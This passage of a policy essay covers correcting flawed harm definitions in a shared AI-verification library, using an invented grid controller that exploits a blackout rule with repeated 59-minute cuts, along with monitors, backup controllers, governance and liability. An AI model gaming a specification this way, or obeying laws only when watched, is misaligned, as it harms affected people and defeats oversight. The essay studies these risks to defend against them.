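These three cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often sharing goes well. It is also impossible to count the flaws there would have been if every website had written its own encryption software. The cases do suggest that a shared fix can spread quickly, and that the qualified review which justifies sharing often doesn't happen unless someone pays for it.

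### Correcting an entry

ARIA has not published a procedure for withdrawing an entry, but these cases suggest what such a procedure would need. Suppose 200 deployments hold certificates based on the old SeriousBlackout rule, which counts only single power cuts longer than 60 minutes. A nurse reports that one of her patients has had 24 power cuts of 59 minutes each in a day.

The library's maintainers first have to find everything that depends on the rule. Log4j's maintainers did not know who used their software, and the Board found that this slowed the response. Dependencies are easier to trace in a specification library, because a proof checker has to load every definition that a certificate relies on, directly or indirectly. The store could record these definitions as the checker loads them. The record would not cover a team that had copied the rule into a private system, so the library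 might require users to register each deployment before claiming that it uses an approved entry.

Direct warnings are worth the effort. In an experiment with 150,000 machines affected by Heartbleed, Li and colleagues found that notification increased patching by nearly 50%.

Next, someone with authority withdraws the entry or narrows its permitted use. Withdrawal should stop new certificates from relying on the entry but leave its text available, because people still need to know what the old certificates guaranteed. SeriousBlackout might stay in the library under a narrower name, such as LongSingleInterruption, with a note that it doesn't limit repeated cuts. A model that leaves out solar panels could remain in use for towns with few of them.

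Returning to an earlier version is sometimes the quickest remedy. In *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), CISA advised people to replace the two compromised versions with an older one, such as 5.4.6, and then look for signs of an attack. This works if a recent change introduced the fault. SeriousBlackout has had the same gap since its first version, so it has no safe earlier version to return to.

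The library's maintainers also have to decide when to publish the correction. Log4j's developers worked on their fix in public from 29 November 2021. On 9 December, a day before the official upgrade, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suspect that someone had learned of the flaw from the draft release, but could not confirm this. A correction to a threat model in a cybersecurity entry could also show attackers where to look. Keeping the correction to the blackout rule secret would achieve little, because the controllers are already exploiting the gap, and the customers deserve to know about it.

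An error may take more than one correction to fix. Log4j's developers released three more upgrades in the 18 days after the first, as researchers found further problems, and this contributed to what the Board calls "patching fatigue". This is a reason to fully review a corrected definition in a specification library, even when users are pressing for a quick answer.

### Which certificates survive

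Rechecking the 200 old proofs against a corrected definition takes computer time but little human work. If an old proof fails, an AI system can search for a new proof about the same controller, which may still be safe under the new rule. If the system finds no proof, it may find a counterexample for retraining, such as a day with 24 cuts. In its February 2025 call for proposals, ARIA asks the software teams to provide such counterexamples, or at least informative error messages, when verification fails.

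When a correction makes a definition of harm more lenient, there is no need to re-check compliance with a limit on total harm. Everything that counts as harm under the new definition also counted under the old one, so the probability of harm can only stay the same or fall.

But the shortcut fails for the 2024 thesis's sample specification, which compares the controller with doing nothing. Suppose the threshold for a harmful power cut rises from 60 minutes to 120, and one day a customer loses power for 150 minutes with the controller in charge but would have lost it for 70 minutes if the controller had done nothing. Both cuts are harmful under the old threshold, but only the 150-minute cut is harmful under the new one.

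| Threshold | Harmed if the AI does nothing? | Harmed if the AI acts? | Counts against the AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 120 minutes | No | Yes | Yes |

The more lenient definition makes this day count against the controller, so adopting it could void a certificate. The library should therefore re-check every comparative certificate after any change to the definition of harm, whether the change makes it stricter or more lenient.

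Corrections to a world model are simpler if the guarantee covers every possibility in a set. The old proofs stay valid if a correction only removes possibilities from the set, but added possibilities require new checks. For example, a correction that adds rooftop solar would require new checks because the old proofs don't cover a sunny afternoon when a street produces more power than it uses.

### What running systems do in the meantime

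A power grid can't stop while somebody searches for new proofs, so the operator has to choose between keeping the old controller, restricting it and replacing it.

In 2024, Dalrymple described one possible arrangement, a black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, a verifier confirms that a backup controller would very likely still be able to return the system to a safe state after the action. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, since the previous step's check already confirmed that it would very likely be able to restore safety. The backup must be verifiably safe but doesn't have to be efficient. Ammann also suggests certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together.

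This protects the grid when a particular action is unsafe under the existing definition. It gives much less protection when the definition is wrong, because engineers probably certified the backup against the same entry. A backup that shares the SeriousBlackout rule might respond to a shortage with 59-minute cuts too. So each deployment also needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the faulty entry, such as the procedures human operators followed before the AI was introduced.

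A temporary restriction may be enough. During the Log4j response, engineers who couldn't upgrade right away blocked suspicious traffic, deleted the file that contained the vulnerable code or disconnected machines. A grid operator could forbid the controller from cutting off the same street more than once a day. But a controller that can no longer rotate short outages might respond to a shortage by leaving one street without power for three hours, which violates even the old rule. The operator should at least simulate days with shortages before adding the restriction.

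Replacing the AI controller can also do harm. In the earlier example of a million scenarios, the AI reduced the number of harmful ones from 10,000 to 1,150. If the gap in the definition hides harm in another 2,000 scenarios, switching the AI off would still increase the total from 3,150 to 10,000. The operator should stop the AI immediately only if the gap hides harm in more than 8,850 scenarios, or if the hidden harms are much more serious than the ones the AI prevents.

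All 200 operators might receive the warning in the same minute. If each neighbourhood has 300 cars charging at 7 kW and every operator stops them at once, demand falls by 420 MW. Operators could make each sudden drop smaller by switching in groups of 20 neighbourhoods, with a pause between groups. The Board noted a similar problem with Log4j, where installing the upgrade quickly could disrupt an organisation's work.

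### What the planned storage would catch

The programme's planned database, which would merge changes by their meaning instead of line by line, should make much of this easier.

For example, two engineers might separately change a neighbourhood model. In the model, ordinary demand peaks at 7 MW, up to 300 chargers at 7 kW each add 2.1 MW, and the transformer can carry 10 MW. One engineer raises the limit to 400 chargers, which brings the peak to 9.8 MW. The other discovers that the transformer can carry only 9.5 MW and corrects its capacity in the model. Either change alone keeps the peak within the transformer's capacity. Because the changes alter different lines of text, ordinary version control would combine them without reporting a conflict. The planned software would report that the combined model breaks the constraint "peak load must not exceed the transformer's capacity" by 0.3 MW.

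The database would also accept some writes only with a proof. Ammann wants this checking to be incremental, so that adding a fact doesn't mean re-checking everything. If the database also records which proofs use which definitions, incremental checking could help with corrections too. After a change to SeriousBlackout, the software would re-check the 200 certificates that use it, but not unrelated proofs about water pumps.

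The library should let reviewers add a corrected definition as a new version, without proof that every existing certificate still holds, and mark each old certificate as valid only for the version it used. Requiring that proof would protect users from accidental damage, but it would also block the correction to SeriousBlackout, which is meant to make some certificates fail.

Each AI agent is meant to work on its own copy of the database, and changes spread between copies later. This is faster than waiting for a central server, but an agent that has been offline could keep building on a withdrawn entry, so the software should check the current status of every entry before it issues a certificate for a working system. ARIA's 2025 call also asks for cryptographic protection against tampering and for flexible permissions. These could stop an outsider from changing a definition of harm, but they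 would not have stopped the xz attacker, who had the maintainer's permission.

None of this catches the original mistake in SeriousBlackout, because the proofs about the rule are valid. To detect it, the software would also need a formal statement of what people wanted, such as "no household should spend most of the day without power". If someone had written that statement, it would already have been part of the specification.

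The same limit applies to a wrong parameter. The database can correctly calculate the consequences of a failure rate of one in 100,000, but the rate itself has to come from people or measurements.

### Monitoring for departures from the model

Run-time monitoring compares what happens on the grid with what the world model allows. Dalrymple suggests focusing on the quantities that the safety proof depends on. If a proof assumes that at most 300 chargers are on, the operator should count how many are on. A change in the colour of the cars doesn't affect the guarantee, even if it is new.

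The monitor is the best of the planned tools for finding outdated models. It can raise an alarm on the first sunny day when homes send more power into the grid than the model allows, before anyone is harmed. Sharing the entry then helps, because an alarm in one neighbourhood can warn the other 199 that use it.

Monitors also have to avoid too many false alarms. If 200 sites each check 50 conditions every five minutes, they make 2.88 million checks a day. Even a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about three a day. The library could send an alarm from a single site to the local operator and involve its reviewers only when several sites report the same departure.

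But a monitor of this kind won't detect a definition of harm that is too narrow. The model predicted the 59-minute cuts, so the data match it. Detecting the error requires information from outside the model, such as customer complaints, hospital admissions or calls from people like the nurse. A library should have a simple form for reporting that a certified system is hurting people, without requiring the sender to know which entry is at fault.

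### Why users may resist a stricter definition

Suppose 170 of the 200 certificates still hold under the corrected blackout rule. The operators with the other 30 have to retrain their controllers, buy more batteries or run the grid less efficiently. They bear these costs immediately, while the benefit goes to customers who may never learn that the rule changed. Nothing appears to have gone wrong to these operators, because the controller passed its checks, no monitor raised an alarm, and the certificate is still a correct proof about the old definition.

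Heartbleed suggests how strong this reluctance could be. Most website owners failed to finish the repair, even though it would have protected their own secret keys. Operators have less reason to hurry when an error endangers someone else's patients.

Over time, this could make a library's definitions weaker. Suppose ten definitions are too broad and ten are too narrow. Engineers report eight of the broad ones because each blocks a useful controller, but people notice only two of the narrow ones. After reviewers correct these ten, two definitions are still too broad and eight are still too narrow. Each correction was justified, but the share of mistakes that let bad controllers through has risen from half to four-fifths. The library's reviewers could counter this by spending more time searching for gaps than handling complaints about strictness.

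Operators can also have good reasons to resist a correction. The corrected rule might be too broad, or switching off the 30 controllers might harm more people than the gap did. The library's maintainers should ask the operators for evidence, such as simulated days under the old and corrected rules, and publish it so that customers can respond.

It would help to agree on how corrections affect certificates before any are issued. The library could give every certificate an expiry date and allow operators 90 days to meet a stricter definition, or no time if people are in immediate danger. During those 90 days, each affected certificate should show that it relies on a withdrawn entry, so that a hospital deciding whether to depend on the grid can keep its own generators ready.

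## Who approves a definition of harm and answers for it

Somebody needs the authority to withdraw a blackout rule from a library or to give operators 90 days to meet a stricter one. Somebody also had to decide that the original rule was good enough to use. Suppose the nurse's patient, who had 24 power cuts of 59 minutes in one day, relies on a home ventilator with a four-hour battery. The minute of power between cuts hardly recharges the battery, so it runs out and the patient ends up in hospital.

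### Five roles, five defences

At least five people or organisations had some part in this, and each could point to another.

| Role | On the grid | Possible defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | The engineer who wrote the blackout rule | "I wrote it for homes without ventilators." |
| Reviewer | The specialist who tested the rule | "It says what the author meant. I didn't choose where to use it." |
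| Approver | The body that allowed others to rely on the rule | "The reviewers reported no fault." |
| Deployer | The network operator that runs the controller | "We used an approved definition, and the certificate was valid." |
| Liable party | Whoever has to compensate the patient, perhaps the controller's manufacturer | "The controller did only what the specification allowed." |

All five statements could be true, but nobody had the job of checking whether anyone on these streets used a ventilator. The deployer is best placed to check because it has the customer records. The approval should make that check a condition of using the rule.

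One organisation can hold several roles, but some combinations are risky. An operator that approves its own definition of harm saves money whenever the definition is too narrow. Having one person both review and approve an entry is less harmful, but that person may assume the risk is acceptable because the text matches what the author meant. An approver needs the authority to accept a risk on behalf of the people who will bear it, but doesn't have to be a better mathematician than the reviewer.

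A library can assign four of these roles in its own rules, but not liability to an injured patient, which depends on the law.

### What became of the sociotechnical gate

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple warned that a method for certifying AI systems against any specification could also certify them against specifications that ignore some of the people affected. The programme's original plan therefore included a "sociotechnical gate" in the machine-learning strand. Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, and every new deployment, release or publication would need a go/no-go decision. Dalrymple did not make clear whether the stakeholders or the gate's own staff would make that decision.

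The gate tested whether expected benefits exceed risks, whereas the thesis's sample formula limits harm alone. The grid controller that prevented 9,000 harms and caused 150 in a million scenarios would probably pass the gate but fails the formula. A controller that causes no harm and does nothing useful would satisfy the formula, though it might still fail the gate.

Dalrymple also wanted the organisation doing the machine-learning work to have a diverse board. Its sole mission would be to ensure that the benefits of anything the organisation released substantially exceeded the risks.

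By October 2024, ARIA had moved the social and legal work from the machine-learning strand to the tooling strand, as TA1.4. Its call for proposals offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, with another £1 million set aside for a second phase to evaluate the technology's social effects. Because of the move, this research survived when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in 2025, but the cancellation ended plans for the organisation and its board.

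In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann treats the remaining problems as research questions. She asks how to make choices about acceptable risk legitimate to the people they affect, and what institutions could keep the results accountable and open to challenge. If this research succeeds, specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". She does not name a body that would approve them, and the governance of the open-source tools is still undecided.

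ARIA expected to open the second phase in late 2026. On 3 December, its funding page listed the original call as archived and showed no call for a second phase. Projects that started in March 2025 and used all 18 months would have finished around September.

### What the six teams have worked on

ARIA lists six teams under TA1.4. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads the project closest to the missing approval step, "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure". According to its page *Adoption*, the foundation designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. A library could use the page's practical guide to commission such a process from an outside provider. The page does not present a finished specification produced by deliberation.

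Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads the work on law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to obey human laws. ARIA helped fund a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 that brought together more than 40 scholars (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026).

Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute lead a project to build a research field around better formal models of society. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), on which both are lead authors, proposes aligning institutions together with AI systems, using "thick models of value". These are meant to represent what people care about in more detail than a list of preferences does. For a grid, such a model might record not only which tariff a household prefers, but also that it wants reliable power because someone there depends on a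 machine.

Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang are working on privacy-preserving verification. Dalrymple's thesis suggests using zero-knowledge proofs for this, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A supplier could prove that its controller meets the blackout rule without disclosing the controller. The method would hide only what the supplier chooses to keep private, so the rule could still be public. It should be, because people need to be able to read a definition of harm to contest it.

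Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations leads a project on how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves. The sixth team, led by Markus Brill, studies how to combine people's views on safety. Its results can be tried on the grid.

### Setting one limit for three parties

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to when its members disagree. Each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. The method then returns every option that passes, which may be all of them or none. Choosing among those that pass is a separate decision.

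They give three reasons for rejecting an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Suppose patients, other households and the network operator each send one delegate to choose a limit on the daily chance that the controller causes a serious blackout. A stricter limit means higher bills. These are the delegates' invented views, with each one's ranking in brackets:

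| Daily limit | Patients | Households | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Accept (1) | Reject (4) | Reject (5) |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accept (2) | Accept (2) | Reject (4) |
| 1 in 10,000 | Reject (3) | Accept (1) | Accept (3) |
| 1 in 1,000 | Reject (4) | Accept (3) | Accept (2) |
| 1 in 100 | Reject (5) | Reject (5) | Accept (1) |

If two acceptances out of three are enough, the three middle limits all pass. An operator allowed to choose among them will then pick the limit of 1 in 1,000, over the patients' objection.

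The method that Dong and colleagues favour for combining majority support with minority protection is the approval-weighted veto core. A group that rejects an option can block it if

objectors ÷ approvers > 1 − b,

where b is the share of all the options that every member of the group prefers to this one. A group therefore has more power to block an option it ranks near the bottom, and less power when many others accept that option.

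The limit of one in 1,000 has one objector and two approvers, a ratio of 0.5. The patients prefer three of the five options to it, so b is 0.6 and the right-hand side is 0.4. Since 0.5 is greater than 0.4, the patients can block it. The operator can block one in 100,000 by the same calculation. The patients also object to one in 10,000, but they prefer only two options to it, so the right-hand side is 0.6 and they cannot block it with 0.5. Two objectors can always block an option with one approver, which removes the strictest and loosest limits and leaves only one in 10,000.

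Other methods give different results from the same views:

| Method | Limits that pass |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone must accept | None |
| A majority must accept | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Veto power in proportion to a group's share of all voters | The same three |
| The same, with everyone's veto power doubled | None |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average of the three favourite limits | About 1 in 300 |

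The operator's limit of one in 100 almost entirely determines the average because it is so much larger than the other two. Even if the patients had demanded a limit of zero, the average would hardly have changed.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets covering elections, ethical judgements of AI answers, kidney allocation, self-driving cars and simulated votes. None of the data concerned a safety limit for a machine. In 37 of the 60 kidney cases, majority approval accepted an option that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In all 60, the proportional veto accepted an option that most people rejected. The approval-weighted rule never did either, as their theorems guarantee.

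The rule also assumes that people answer truthfully. If the operator pretends to find one in 10,000 unacceptable, nothing passes, and the operator gains if the grid keeps running under an older, looser limit in the meantime.

Whoever writes the list of options has even more influence. Suppose somebody adds limits of one in 10 and one in two, which all three delegates reject and the operator ranks last. The patients now prefer three options out of seven to one in 1,000, so they would need more than 0.57 to block it but still have only 0.5. The two additions have made a limit ten times looser acceptable. An approver should therefore publish the list before anyone votes and record who proposed each item.

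The patients' protection also depends on their share of the votes, which is a third in this example. If all 10,000 customers in a district voted individually and ten of them used ventilators, those ten could not block any of the five limits. This method protects minorities in proportion to their size, but the people a power cut could kill are often a very small group. They need either a guaranteed seat or a minimum standard that no vote can lower.

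A better offer can sometimes settle the matter. If the operator gives each patient a backup battery that lasts two days, the patients may accept a limit of one in 10,000. All three delegates then accept that limit, and the third principle in Dong and colleagues' paper excludes the limits that only some of them accept.

### Who should have the last word

The delegates still need somebody to convene them and give their decision force. ARIA has not chosen among the candidates for that job.

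Domain experts are best at finding mistakes like the 59-minute gap, and they can calculate what a stricter limit would achieve. Suppose tightening the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 costs each of 10,000 households £20 a year. It would prevent about one harmful day every 30 years, for roughly £6 million. Technical expertise isn't enough to decide whether the households should pay that. The decision also depends on whether "harm" on that day means a freezer of spoiled food or a death.

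A regulator can impose one limit on all operators, inspect them and punish those who ignore it. Courts can check whether the regulator followed the law, and ministers answer for it in Parliament. But regulators usually depend on the industry for information, and the industry has more money and time than patients do. Responsibility is also divided. In Great Britain, Ofgem regulates energy companies and the Health and Safety Executive enforces safety law, so neither might take responsibility for a single entry called "harmed".

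Public deliberation gives a say to people who would bear the risk. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, and cites early trials by Meta and Anthropic. On a power grid, a group that included patients would probably have asked about repeated cuts. However, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) concludes that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. Translation is also a problem, because members of the public would approve a rule in words but the proof would use a formula. The public could instead approve a set of example days, with a verdict on each, and reviewers could test the formula against those.

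Existing law has a great advantage over all of these because legislatures and courts have already settled many disputes about harm. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for building obedience to law into AI agents so that their widespread use does not threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal side workable, since Spanish law already recognises entities that have duties without being full legal persons. She is less optimistic about the technical side, because an agent might obey the law only while someone is watching. A proof that an agent obeys the law would help, but someone would first have to turn the law into a formal specification.

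The law also has gaps. In Great Britain, a household can claim the standard payment for repeated unplanned power cuts only after four cuts in a year, each lasting at least three hours. The patient's 24 cuts of 59 minutes would not count. Lawmakers created these payments to compensate customers for poor service, not to define every harm that an optimising controller might cause.

Finally, the library could offer several definitions and let each deployer choose. A hospital's own network could use a very strict one, while a warehouse might accept more interruptions for a lower price, and neither would have to wait for a national agreement. This works well when the deployer bears the consequences. But households can't switch to a different local network, so a network operator could pick the definition that is cheapest to meet without losing customers.

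AI companies already set their own safety thresholds in a similar way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that they have done so ad hoc and with limited justification, and warns of a race to the bottom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for making the risk it will tolerate depend on what other companies do. An operator could likewise argue for the narrower blackout rule on the grounds that the neighbouring network already uses it.

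A combined arrangement probably has the fewest problems. Affected groups would judge example days and possible limits, experts would report the drawbacks of each limit and whether the formula matches the groups' judgments, and a regulator would make and defend the decision. Deployers could then choose any approved definition at least as strict as that decision requires. This would be slow, so it makes sense only for entries that many people depend on.

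### How three existing systems divide the work

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published numbers for tolerable risk for decades. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector recommended that HSE publish guidelines. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these:

| Annual risk | HSE's view |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 in 1,000 of death, for a worker | Generally unacceptable |
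| Above 1 in 10,000 of death, for a member of the public exposed to it for society's benefit | Generally unacceptable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 of death, for either | Broadly acceptable |
| Above 1 in 5,000 of a single accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable |

Between the upper and lower limits, an organisation must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The figures are guidance, not law, but the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

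HSE needs separate numbers for the risk to individuals and the risk of large accidents because the two can conflict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this distinction to Chauncey Starr's work on how societies judge risk, and argues that society has accepted no comparable tolerance for AI. In its TA1.4 call for proposals, ARIA asks for research on adapting societal risk curves to AI. Such a curve shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people, so it can allow accidents that kill one person more often than accidents that kill 50.

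If "harmed" means killed, we can compare the thesis's sample limit with these figures. The limit allows a 3.6% risk per year. Spread evenly over 10,000 people, that is 3.6 in a million for each person, a little above HSE's "broadly acceptable" level. But one patient could bear nearly all of the risk, at about 360 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. The formula would also allow an accident that kills 50 people once every 28 years. A harm entry therefore needs at least two more limits, one for each individual and one for large accidents.

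A company assesses its own risks and remains responsible for them, usually without HSE approving its work in advance. But some dangerous installations, such as offshore oil platforms, need a regulator to accept a safety case before they operate. A company can appeal to an employment tribunal against an enforcement notice. It pays for its own safety measures, and also for HSE's time if an inspector finds a serious enough breach.

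The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, come closer to a library. A protection profile is a reusable specification for one type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. It lists the threats the product must resist, the assumptions about where people will use it, and the security requirements. The maker of a particular product writes a second document, called a security target, and can claim that it conforms to the profile. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body signs the certificate.

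This two-part structure would suit a harm definition. The library entry would be the profile, and each operator would write its own target describing its streets, its customers and the evidence for every assumption. A widely used profile for network devices assumes that nobody hostile can physically reach the device and that its administrators are trustworthy, so a buyer who reads it can see that the certificate doesn't cover attacks by an intruder on the premises or a corrupt administrator.

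Approvers are also easy to identify. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency runs, approves profiles for products used in national security systems and publishes how it resolves disputes about what the profiles require. Manufacturers pay for the evaluation, so laboratories have a commercial reason to please them, although the certification body checks the laboratories' work. Certificates normally expire after five years. The main difference from the grid is that a protection profile mostly serves the organisation buying the product, while a blackout rule affects people who bought nothing from the controller's manufacturer.

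Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act have more legal force. The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk AI system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity counts as high-risk. The company that provides such a system assesses it without an outside body and signs the declaration of conformity.

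An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The standards, originally due in April 2025, are also late.

The Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no number. Standards committees may end up deciding what is acceptable. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, although the bodies involved have little experience with fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that more than half the members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. The EU funds some consumer, environmental and trade union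 groups to take part, but they have much less capacity than companies to follow years of technical meetings.

In defence of the committees, somebody has to decide how to measure a blackout, and legislators would do it badly. The Commission must also check a standard before publishing its reference. The objection is much stronger when a committee decides how many blackouts a patient has to accept, because that is not a technical question.

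Public access to standards has improved somewhat. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. People previously had to buy them. The same argument would probably apply to a private library whose definitions gained similar legal effect in the EU.

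| | HSE's risk figures | Protection profiles | Harmonised standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes them | HSE, with public consultation | Groups of manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies | Committees of CEN and CENELEC |
| Who signs for a particular system | The company; sometimes a regulator must accept its safety case | A national certification body | The provider, for a grid controller |
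| Who can challenge a decision | The company, at a tribunal | The manufacturer; under the EU's own scheme, anyone can complain about a certificate | A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard; anyone can complain about a system |
| Who pays | The company and taxpayers | The manufacturer | Committee members' employers, the EU and providers |

None of these gives the patient a direct appeal against the definition itself. In Britain, a court can review whether HSE acted lawfully, but it would not normally decide whether one in 10,000 is the right number. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI and requires some deployers to assess its effects on fundamental rights, but it exempts critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, from both.

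### Liability in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) would give the patient the clearest claim. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An older controller is still covered by the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind.

Under the new directive, software, including an AI system that a customer uses over the internet, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes injury, harm to private property and loss of private data, but a café could not use the directive to claim for a day's lost sales.

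The manufacturer of the grid controller could show the court a valid proof certificate as evidence of care, but the patient doesn't need to prove carelessness. A court could decide that people are entitled to expect more than one minute of electricity an hour. A manufacturer has a defence if the law required the feature that made the product defective, but a definition that a library approved and the manufacturer chose to use would not qualify. In most member states, the manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about the 59-minute gap, which a reviewer could find in an afternoon.

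The patient could not easily read a proof with millions of lines. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that people can understand, and an approval record would be one of the first documents a lawyer asked for. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or caused the damage, provided the claimant shows this is likely.

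The library is treated differently because the directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A company that sold access to the library, or supplied entries as part of a paid service, could lose this protection.

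It is also uncertain whether a definition of harm is a product, and no court has decided this for a formal specification. According to the directive's recitals, product liability should not apply to information, including "the mere source code of software". A definition looks more like information if engineers use it only to check a controller before deployment, and more like a software component if it runs inside the controller's safety monitor.

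If the network operator wrote the controller for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer. Otherwise, a claim against the operator for careless use would usually depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

In Great Britain, the patient would have a harder case. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and it is doubtful whether software on its own counts as goods. The Law Commission has begun a review of the Act. For now, the patient might have to prove negligence, and the operator could answer that it used a reviewed definition and a valid certificate.

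An approver might be liable too. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that an organisation whose surveyor let a damaged ship sail owed no such duty to the owners of the lost cargo. A patient's injury is more like the first case. But the inspector had examined the aircraft that crashed, whereas the approver of a library entry may never have seen the grid on which somebody uses it. The more precisely an approval describes where people may use the entry, the easier it is to tell whether the approver or the deployer made the mistake.

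Approvers might respond to this risk by refusing to approve anything, or by attaching so many warnings that the approval has no value. Insurance funded by a charge on commercial deployments would help. The people who profit from reusing a definition would then help pay for its mistakes, without any charge to volunteers who report faults or propose corrections.

### What an approval record should contain

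ARIA has not published a format for approval records. The fields below are inferred from the failures and legal rules described above. They are filled in for a corrected blackout rule, using invented details.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Approver | A named official at the regulator, with the legal power used and any financial interests |
| Scope | Version 2 of the rule, for 1,000 listed households, with no hospitals or home ventilators, at a limit of 1 in 10,000 per day |
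| Evidence seen | Two review reports, 40 example days, and simulated days from a controller trained to exploit the rule; no evidence on low voltage |
| Dissent | The patients' delegate wanted 1 in 100,000, because some residents may need a ventilator later |
| Expiry | 1 January 2029, or the day any listed household starts using a ventilator |
| Route of appeal | Any resident can appeal free of charge to a panel that includes nobody who approved the rule |

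The scope should specify the exact version of the text, what the operator should check before using the rule, and how often to check it again. Here, the operator would have to ask households about ventilators and give them a simple way to report a new one.

Approvers rarely have all the evidence they want, so it matters that the record lists what they did not see. If low voltage later damages someone's medical equipment, the record will show that the approval never covered that risk. Dissent is also worth recording, because a team that later considers the rule for a street with several ventilators may learn more from the patients' objection than from the approval.

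An expiry date means someone has to review the rule again even if no one complains. But if an approval lapses before it is renewed, a grid could be left without a valid controller. The record should therefore name the operator's fallback, and the approver should start the new review several months before the approval expires.

The appeal panel needs the power to suspend an approval, not only to recommend a change. As with fault reports, residents should be able to appeal without knowing which entry caused the problem.
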